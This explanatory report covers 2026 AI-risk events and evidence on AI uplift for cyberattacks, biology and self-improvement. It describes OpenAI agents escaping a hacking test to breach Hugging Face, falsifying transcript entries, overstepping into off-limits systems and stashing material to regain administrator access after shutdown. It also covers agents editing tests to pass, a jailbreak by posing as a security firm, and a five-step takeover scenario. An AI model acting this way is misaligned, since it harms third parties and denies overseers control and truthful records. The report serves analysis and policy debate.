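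At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer, and the agents seldom wrote about deceiving people. But anyone investigating later must rely on much the same records. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use, whereas Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs. The investigators could not check, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

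### How it ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those directing the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach three days later, without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI's alarm on 19 July concerned its own network rather than the Hugging Face breach. Agents had turned back to that network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests that day. On 20 July they connected the activity to the breach and warned Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

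OpenAI lost oversight of its agents for those eleven days, but it could still stop them. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, in tests it had started, so they had not obtained their own hardware. They were also not a full rogue deployment, because OpenAI knew they were running, though not what they were doing.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require any single agent to keep running, because shutting down a group of agents does not remove what they have stored for the next group.

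### What the investigators could not see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on site and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The review therefore did not cover the origins in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators also agreed on their seven questions with OpenAI in advance. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. The investigators write that they accepted no payment and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts marked in the text.

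Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not read them all. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and may have made the swarm look more impressive or better coordinated than it was. They also could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

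Despite these limits, the finding about the scale of the cooperation is fairly secure. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Claims that agents rarely did something, such as try to deceive people, are less secure because an automated search can easily miss a few serious cases.

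### Other cases of misbehaviour

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The accompanying catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the 44 agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The false entries in July's transcripts went further than these cases, even if they were only tests.

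The catalogue cannot show how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests and chose 18 because they were interesting. Another 21 cases came from the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models, so a company that discloses more will look worse. METR also points out that it can't count incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

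Researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding site, and made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onwards. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had known for weeks and said it had kept quiet because the case resembled others it had already disclosed. It then promised standards for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover them, which leaves disclosure up to the companies.

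OpenAI published six cases under its new standards in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical" but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

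In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The public learned of it in late September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) used emails and text messages to show further delays within the government.

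Anthropic has had its own incidents, which Amodei describes as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering during a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had permitted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed this and two other incidents at Level 2 on the think tank's loss-of-control scale. These incidents make it hard to blame the Hugging Face attack on one badly trained model or one careless company. The known harm from all these cases is still small.

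### How far is it from here to a takeover?

Cotra drew a much darker conclusion than the joint investigation did, writing only in a personal capacity a few days after it appeared. Six months earlier, a typical documented case had involved a single agent that edited a test so that its work would pass. Measured from there, Cotra felt that the July incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The rest of the way would go roughly as follows:

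1. Agents set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that might expose it.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group, and try to make those models serve its interests.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, including the development of their successors, until the group effectively runs it.
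5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, and the group can then seize power by force.

Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, but does not predict a takeover by then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some support for expecting that capability. It had already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

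The evidence does not extend to the second step, in which the deployment has to survive people looking for it. METR's catalogue describes this as well beyond anything agents had shown they could do. The July agents went unnoticed for days largely because OpenAI was not looking. Once Hugging Face and OpenAI did look, each shut them out within a few days. The agents' aims were also tied to a test, which is quite different from aiming to stay hidden and keep running for months. Some of them ended their own runs to help others pass the test.

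Cotra replies that the agents were barely trying to hide from people, and could easily have been much harder to catch if they had tried. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to infer safety from OpenAI having caught them. But it also means that the incident is not an example of agents with the aim that the rest of the chain requires.

It is becoming easier to imagine AI agents hiding misbehaviour better. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of Astra, its next model, could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

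Amodei warns that a swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months. He imagines one that is no more misaligned than July's but considerably more capable. It would need to break into a vast number of networks and stay in them, but it would not need to capture an AI company or corrupt later models.

Software has spread beyond its author's control before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recalls the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988 to measure the size of the network. The worm had no intelligence and its author intended no damage, yet it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. But system administrators, many of them strangers to one another, took it apart overnight and improvised a defence.

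The July evidence therefore does not show that AI agents can persist on a global scale. Hugging Face removed the intruders from its network about two days after they first ran code there. Amodei's swarm would have to withstand the same response from thousands of organisations at once, many of them using AI to defend themselves. Faster progress, driven partly by AI that helps to build its successors, might eventually make that possible, but the incident does not show how much more capable the agents would need to be.

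### Did OpenAI simply leave the door open?

Some critics think both forecasts start from the wrong description of what happened. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. In Khlaaf's view, talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look extremely powerful.

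Kate Klonick, a law professor, argued along similar lines in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), a month before the full reports appeared. She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick wants lawmakers to concentrate on audits, incident reporting, liability and security standards for internal testing. To support these measures, people need only believe that AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners. A kill switch, by contrast, addresses the problem of an overly powerful machine. OpenAI framed the matter that way, and Klonick suspects that this framing is flattering to the company.

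The August reports support much of this. OpenAI connected tens of thousands of hacking agents to a shared service that could reach the internet. Its staff saw the improvised message board in June and let the test continue. Afterwards the company removed the package store from that environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections, which it could evidently have done earlier. It also found that adding its product's standard instructions could cut the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

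Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. OpenAI traced the behavior to training, which had repeatedly rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems that were off limits. This could also be called an engineering failure, but it is much harder to fix than a network setting. Developers have struggled for at least a decade to stop models from earning rewards in unintended ways. The agents also found several previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. Strict isolation is only an option in tests, because an agent that does research or shopping for a customer has to be online.

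Klonick concedes part of this, writing that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication because they warned of such an event for years while enthusiasts dismissed it as speculation.

Critics also object to describing the agents in human terms, which is a partly separate complaint. Alan Woodward, a computing expert, told Scientific American that the system had not really been "running amok". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for presenting the agents as a succession of secret civilisations, and thought OpenAI had encouraged this way of talking. The investigators' own warning about their AI analysts partly supports the critics. Models learn from human writing, so an agent's use of the word "sacrifice" is little evidence that it has anything resembling loyalty.

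The servers at Hugging Face were just as compromised whatever was going on inside the models, but the explanation matters more for forecasts. If the agents were only applying a habit of cooperation from training to an odd situation, as OpenAI believes, better training and fewer impossible tasks might remove most of the problem. If they have a more general tendency to gather resources and protect their group, a more capable model would be dangerous in many more settings. The investigators were not allowed to examine which explanation is true.

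The Foundation for American Innovation's essay accepts that the incident was serious but calls it a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that complex technology will eventually produce even under excellent management. The essay considers such accidents useful, as when the Morris worm embarrassed the computing profession into creating its first emergency response team. Perrow, however, concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies.

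Learning from accidents also depends on hearing about them. OpenAI overlooked this one for weeks, and outsiders uncovered the German case. The essay acknowledges that the network of response teams created after the worm took until about 2005 to mature, and that nobody will have that long this time. It predicts that deliberately built swarms will be far more dangerous than OpenAI's, and that their makers will not publish a report afterwards.

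## How much does AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. When a person wants to do damage, the danger depends on how much AI adds to what that person could already do with other tools. Researchers call this added ability uplift. The other tools include search engines, textbooks, free hacking software and, for a government, a staff of experts.

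Suppose 5 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and 10 in 100 could with AI. The AI would double their chances. If experts already succeed 90 times in 100, the same AI cannot raise their success rate by much, although it may save them weeks of work. Uplift therefore depends on who is using the model and for what.

### Why a test score is not a measure of harm

Most published figures come from capability tests, in which a model works alone on exercises that can be scored. These tests are cheap to repeat and give early warning of what a model might make possible. But an attacker also has to obtain the model, get around its safeguards, steer it towards something useful and beat a defender. ExploitGym, the set of exercises behind the July incident, leaves out most of these steps. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it even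 switches off the software's standard security protections.

Uplift studies come closer to measuring how much AI helps attackers. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. These studies are slow and expensive, and the volunteers are not criminals or spies. Evidence of actual harm comes from attacks on real victims, usually with no comparison group, because nobody can rerun an attack without the AI.

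### The 2025 spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In September 2025, the company noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

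The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm running defensive tests. Claude then did 80–90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. Anthropic banned the accounts and added new ways to detect similar attacks.

There were real victims, and AI did most of the work, but it is harder to say how much uplift the group received. State-sponsored hackers could break into companies long before Claude existed. The 80–90% figure measures the labour they saved and is weak evidence of how many intrusions would have failed without AI. Saved labour still matters, because if people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which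 had the records and makes the product that the attackers used.

Anthropic has continued to publish cases of misuse that it detected. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups run by a German research institute, lists one of Anthropic's labels for hostile groups under the 2025 report and 37 under *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. The increase could come from more misuse, more customers, better detection or a longer report. Anthropic can count only the people it catches, and they might not have done serious damage if it hadn't caught them.

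### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

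Project Glasswing was a plan to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and some of them might be less careful about who could use their models.

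OpenAI later took a similar approach with Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first. By October, Anthropic was offering qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its models.

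The government-run AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model the institute tested completed it in any attempt.

Some security professionals thought the public reaction to Mythos was excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said that governments' reactions went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effect, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Early users said in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that results depended on skilled people to direct the model and check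 its work.

Two months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company with no human directing them, which weakens the argument that such skills would stay in the laboratory. But OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and given some agents enormous amounts of computing power, conditions that few criminals could reproduce.

### Finding a flaw and using it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June. It distinguished between two skills that an attacker needs and that Anthropic had announced together. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software. The second is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use that weakness to make the software do something forbidden.

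For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were level, partly because they were using results from an earlier version of Mythos, and partly because several older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated strong models.

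The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but these organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a huge program.

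Mythos reported five problems in curl, a library that programs use to transfer data, and one of them was a real but minor vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily audited software, and several AI tools had reportedly examined it before Mythos did. The result might be very different for neglected software, since nobody has already removed the easier flaws.

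Epoch concluded that the main gain in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. That is less dramatic than a leap in discovery, but it saves people a lot of checking. Epoch also rejected the idea that Mythos was only hype. If such models became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, said that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

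### A $100,000 attack on a signature scheme

Most software flaws are programmers' mistakes. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, can also have flaws in its design. These are worse, because every program that follows the design correctly has them too.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was a candidate for a new US standard that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break most of today's signature schemes.

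Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and check the attack. The one researcher who managed the project did not specialize in the branch of mathematics that HAWK relies on. The attack roughly halved the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to regain the original security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

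Anthropic published a second result, an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only when there are seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on the seven-round version but still completely impractical. At first, Mythos's answer was that nobody could improve on the existing work, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for harder ideas.

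Neither result affected any system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, noted in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the two differed greatly in quality. The HAWK attack was also easier to check. Anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, which Mythos had found in a week.

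The HAWK result is stronger evidence of uplift than a benchmark score, because the problem was real and experts had failed to solve it. It also shows a non-specialist doing specialist work, but that person was a researcher at the company that built the model, with a large budget and no safeguards to evade.

### What happened in December

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new standards for resisting quantum computers. One described a theoretical quantum attack on two of those standards. According to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three contained results that supported the security of lattice-based systems.

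Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and cryptography for the US government, announced that AI companies had privately told the government about separate discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

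Many people confused the private discoveries with the published papers. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the two were "not in the same ballpark". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as confirming that the private discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, so Whitehouse's confirmation was a second opinion rather than a separate discovery.

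In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They also moved up the deadline for switching their own systems to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Nobody has publicly shown that AI can read ordinary encrypted traffic. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards, according to the joint statement. The research also did not break RSA-2048, a form of encryption used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report summarised in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Consistent with this, the NSA suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. A US official quoted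 in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) tried to reassure people by saying that nobody needed to hoard food.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. Outsiders cannot test this belief while the methods remain secret. Secrecy is sensible if the weaknesses are real, but it leaves the public relying on the companies and two allied governments.

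The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA was disputing such reports on 8 December. The joint statement did not mention a pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

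### Why new encryption cannot protect old messages

Someone who cannot read an encrypted message today can still copy it and read it later if they learn to break the encryption. The NSA (2026) says that adversaries are already collecting messages for this purpose. Switching to stronger encryption protects only new messages, because the sender cannot change copies that others have already stored.

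Some of an organisation's secrets are at risk if the years it will go on using the old encryption, plus the years its secrets must last, add up to more than the time until someone can break that encryption. For example, if an agency finishes switching in 2030 and its secrets must last 15 years, some could be exposed if anyone breaks the old encryption before 2045. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to finish switching by the end of 2030, and a US order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to switch completely.

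The loss is irreversible in a narrow sense. A bank can replace a stolen password, but no one can make an informant's name or a patient's medical history secret again after it leaks. Such a leak could get people killed or weaken a country, but that is far less severe than the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Breaking a digital signature scheme lets an attacker forge new messages rather than read old ones, so replacing the scheme solves most of the problem. But some devices have the old scheme built into their hardware, and the NSA warns that updating them after purchase may be impossible. Replacing those devices would be expensive but possible.

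Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument that AI has become good at breaking codes just as the world is replacing them anyway, so it can expose weak replacements before anyone depends on them. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses the new kind of encryption, according to Whitehouse. Green's optimism is conditional on AI not undermining all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers might use instead. Anthropic said its November papers had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the main new standards depend on. The NSA has left those standards unchanged.

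### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill as well as knowledge of the steps, because living material is hard to handle and experiments fail for reasons that no manual lists. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. An AI that can answer difficult biology questions might therefore help a beginner very little, or it might supply the troubleshooting that a beginner lacks.

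Hong and colleagues tested this with people in a real laboratory and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with help from AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. The researchers chose their main measure in advance, so they could not pick one afterwards to make the results look better.

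That measure was the share of people who completed the core set of tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the group using only the internet. The difference is about one person and is not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant difference on any single task.

This trial is much better evidence about uplift than a biology quiz, and its results went against the more alarming predictions. But it doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled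 it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and far stronger ones are now available. Negative results can go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's work on codes, its models went within a year from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Biology may change more slowly, because an AI can test an idea about a cipher in seconds, while testing one in biology means waiting for a person to finish an experiment. Even so, a result from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

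The result could also overstate the danger, because a real attacker would have to obtain materials, avoid the police and get past an AI company's safeguards, and the participants did not. Nor does the trial show whether someone with years of laboratory training would gain more from AI than a novice, or less because they already know how to do the work. Repeating it with current models and a wider range of people would reveal much more than another round of written tests.

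### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers non-novel weapons, meaning kinds that people already know how to make, and depends on whether a model could significantly help someone with only basic technical training. The higher one covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past disasters such as the covid-19 pandemic, and mainly concerns teams with expert help.

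In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. That judgement does not settle whether Mythos 5.2 could help with known weapons, so it should not reassure anyone about that risk.

Novices gained little in the trial, but the models are more than a year apart, which may explain much of the difference. A developer can also treat a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot rule out serious help, without having shown that a real novice would succeed. This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, since proof might come only after an attack, but it makes "reached the threshold" weaker evidence of uplift than it sounds.

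Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that the company's tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The higher threshold is especially hard to test, because nobody can safely check whether an AI's design for a new pathogen would work.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

With software, defenders may gain more. A company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and can see parts of a program that an outsider cannot. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said it did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos to be as good as elite researchers but said it had not found entirely new kinds of flaws. That is encouraging, because defenders could in principle find most flaws of familiar kinds before attackers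 do.

After a flaw is found, though, someone still has to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Anthropic acknowledges that the people who do this work are already struggling to keep up with what AI finds. An attacker can skip nearly all of this work and needs only one unfixed flaw. A browser that updates itself overnight should do well, but a hospital or water company running old equipment may do badly.

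A head start helps defenders only if they can fix their systems before attackers catch up. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April. If the trend held, other leading models would have reached the same level by about November. Seven months is enough time to repair a major browser, but not to replace the machines in a power station.

An organisation hit by a cyberattack can also, as a last resort, disconnect its computers and restore them from backups. Cyberattacks can kill people, for instance by shutting down a hospital, and an attack on many essential services at once could be a catastrophe. But most of the damage could be repaired, as long as some working computers and clean backups survived.

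Nothing similar exists for a contagious disease. It spreads before anyone has found a remedy, and the deaths it causes can't be reversed. During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers designed vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, but regulators did not approve the first fully tested one until December 2020. By then the disease had killed more than a million people. Better AI might have saved some of the design time, but most of the delay came from testing the vaccines, manufacturing them and giving them to people.

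The physical work that slows defenders also slows attackers. It is probably the main reason the novices in the trial achieved so little, and it may protect the world for some time. But an attacker with a sufficiently contagious pathogen has to succeed only once, in one place, while defenders then have to reach billions of people. Equal uplift for both sides would therefore be much worse in biology than in software. The most promising defences, such as stockpiled masks, cleaner indoor air and checks on who is ordering synthetic DNA, work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance.

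Cybersecurity also affects biological risk, because a thief who stole a model's weights could remove the safeguards companies use to keep dangerous biological help from the public. VandeHei notes that AI companies are still responsible for their own security.

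## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover and Cotra's five steps both assume that AI will soon be much more capable than it was in July. The main reason to expect this is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because it was getting better at building the next generation.

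The loop matters for irreversibility because people need time to notice and correct a mistake. About ten weeks passed between the first notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May and the day in July when staff began stopping the hacking tests. If models improve slowly, a company may still have much the same system after ten weeks, but if they improve very fast, the flawed model may already have helped train its replacement. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lost control.

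### When does the loop speed up?

The usual model comes from the economics of research. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *R* stand for research effort. Then:

*growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β*

Here *c* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the easy ideas run out.

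While people do the research, *R* grows slowly, since a company can hire only so many of them. If AI does the research, better software also means more research effort from the same chips. In the simplest case, doubling *A* doubles *R*, so *A* can take the place of *R* in the equation:

*growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)*

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, slows if it is smaller, and stays steady if the two are equal. AI can therefore do all the research without causing an explosion, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

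Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes 6 months. If λ exceeds β by 0.32, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the next two take 4.8 and 3.84 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total. If λ falls short of β by the same amount, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

| Doublings | Total improvement | Months, if each takes 0.8 times as long | Months, if each takes equally long | Months, if each takes 1.25 times as long |
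|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 times | 10.8 | 12 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 32 times | 20 | 30 | 49 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 27 | 60 | 200 |

Infinitely many doublings in 30 months is impossible, so something outside the equation would have to stop the process. But the process could become dangerous long before it stops. In the fast case, the sixth doubling of software quality takes about two months, less time than OpenAI took to stop its tests.

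The fast and slow cases also look alike at first. After two doublings they are less than three months apart, and real measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide a gap that small.

### Why the loop might stall

The equation treats research effort as a single thing, but a company also needs chips to run experiments and data to train its models, and writing code faster provides neither. Training a large model can take months whether a person or an AI planned it. Models can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is much harder in subjects where checking an answer means waiting for a real-world result.

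The general principle, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, is that the parts of a process that do not speed up limit how much the whole can speed up. If experiments take a quarter of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project can go at most four times faster. Better software relaxes the limit somewhat, because researchers can then run the same experiment on fewer chips.

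In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond any human. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that a short burst of fast growth is not enough, because such bursts usually end. He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. For example, maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

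This example shows that β is above zero, but whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how β compares with λ. Chips went through about 20 doublings in those four decades, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. If every doubling of quality also doubled the research effort, the loop would have far more effort than it needed. Progress may be harder to sustain in AI software than in chips, but the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out the loop.

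Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer with arithmetic. The loop could hit a bottleneck, or physical limits on energy and the size of transistors. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought much slower gains in tasks such as playing chess and predicting the weather. An AI lab might likewise double the efficiency of its software many times and get models that are only somewhat more intelligent.

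### What the companies report

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

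A reader of a LessWrong post by METR's Thomas Kwa gave another reason for caution. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that the other work has sped up too, or that people are producing a lot of code they would not have written before. Anthropic has at least one example of such extra code. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

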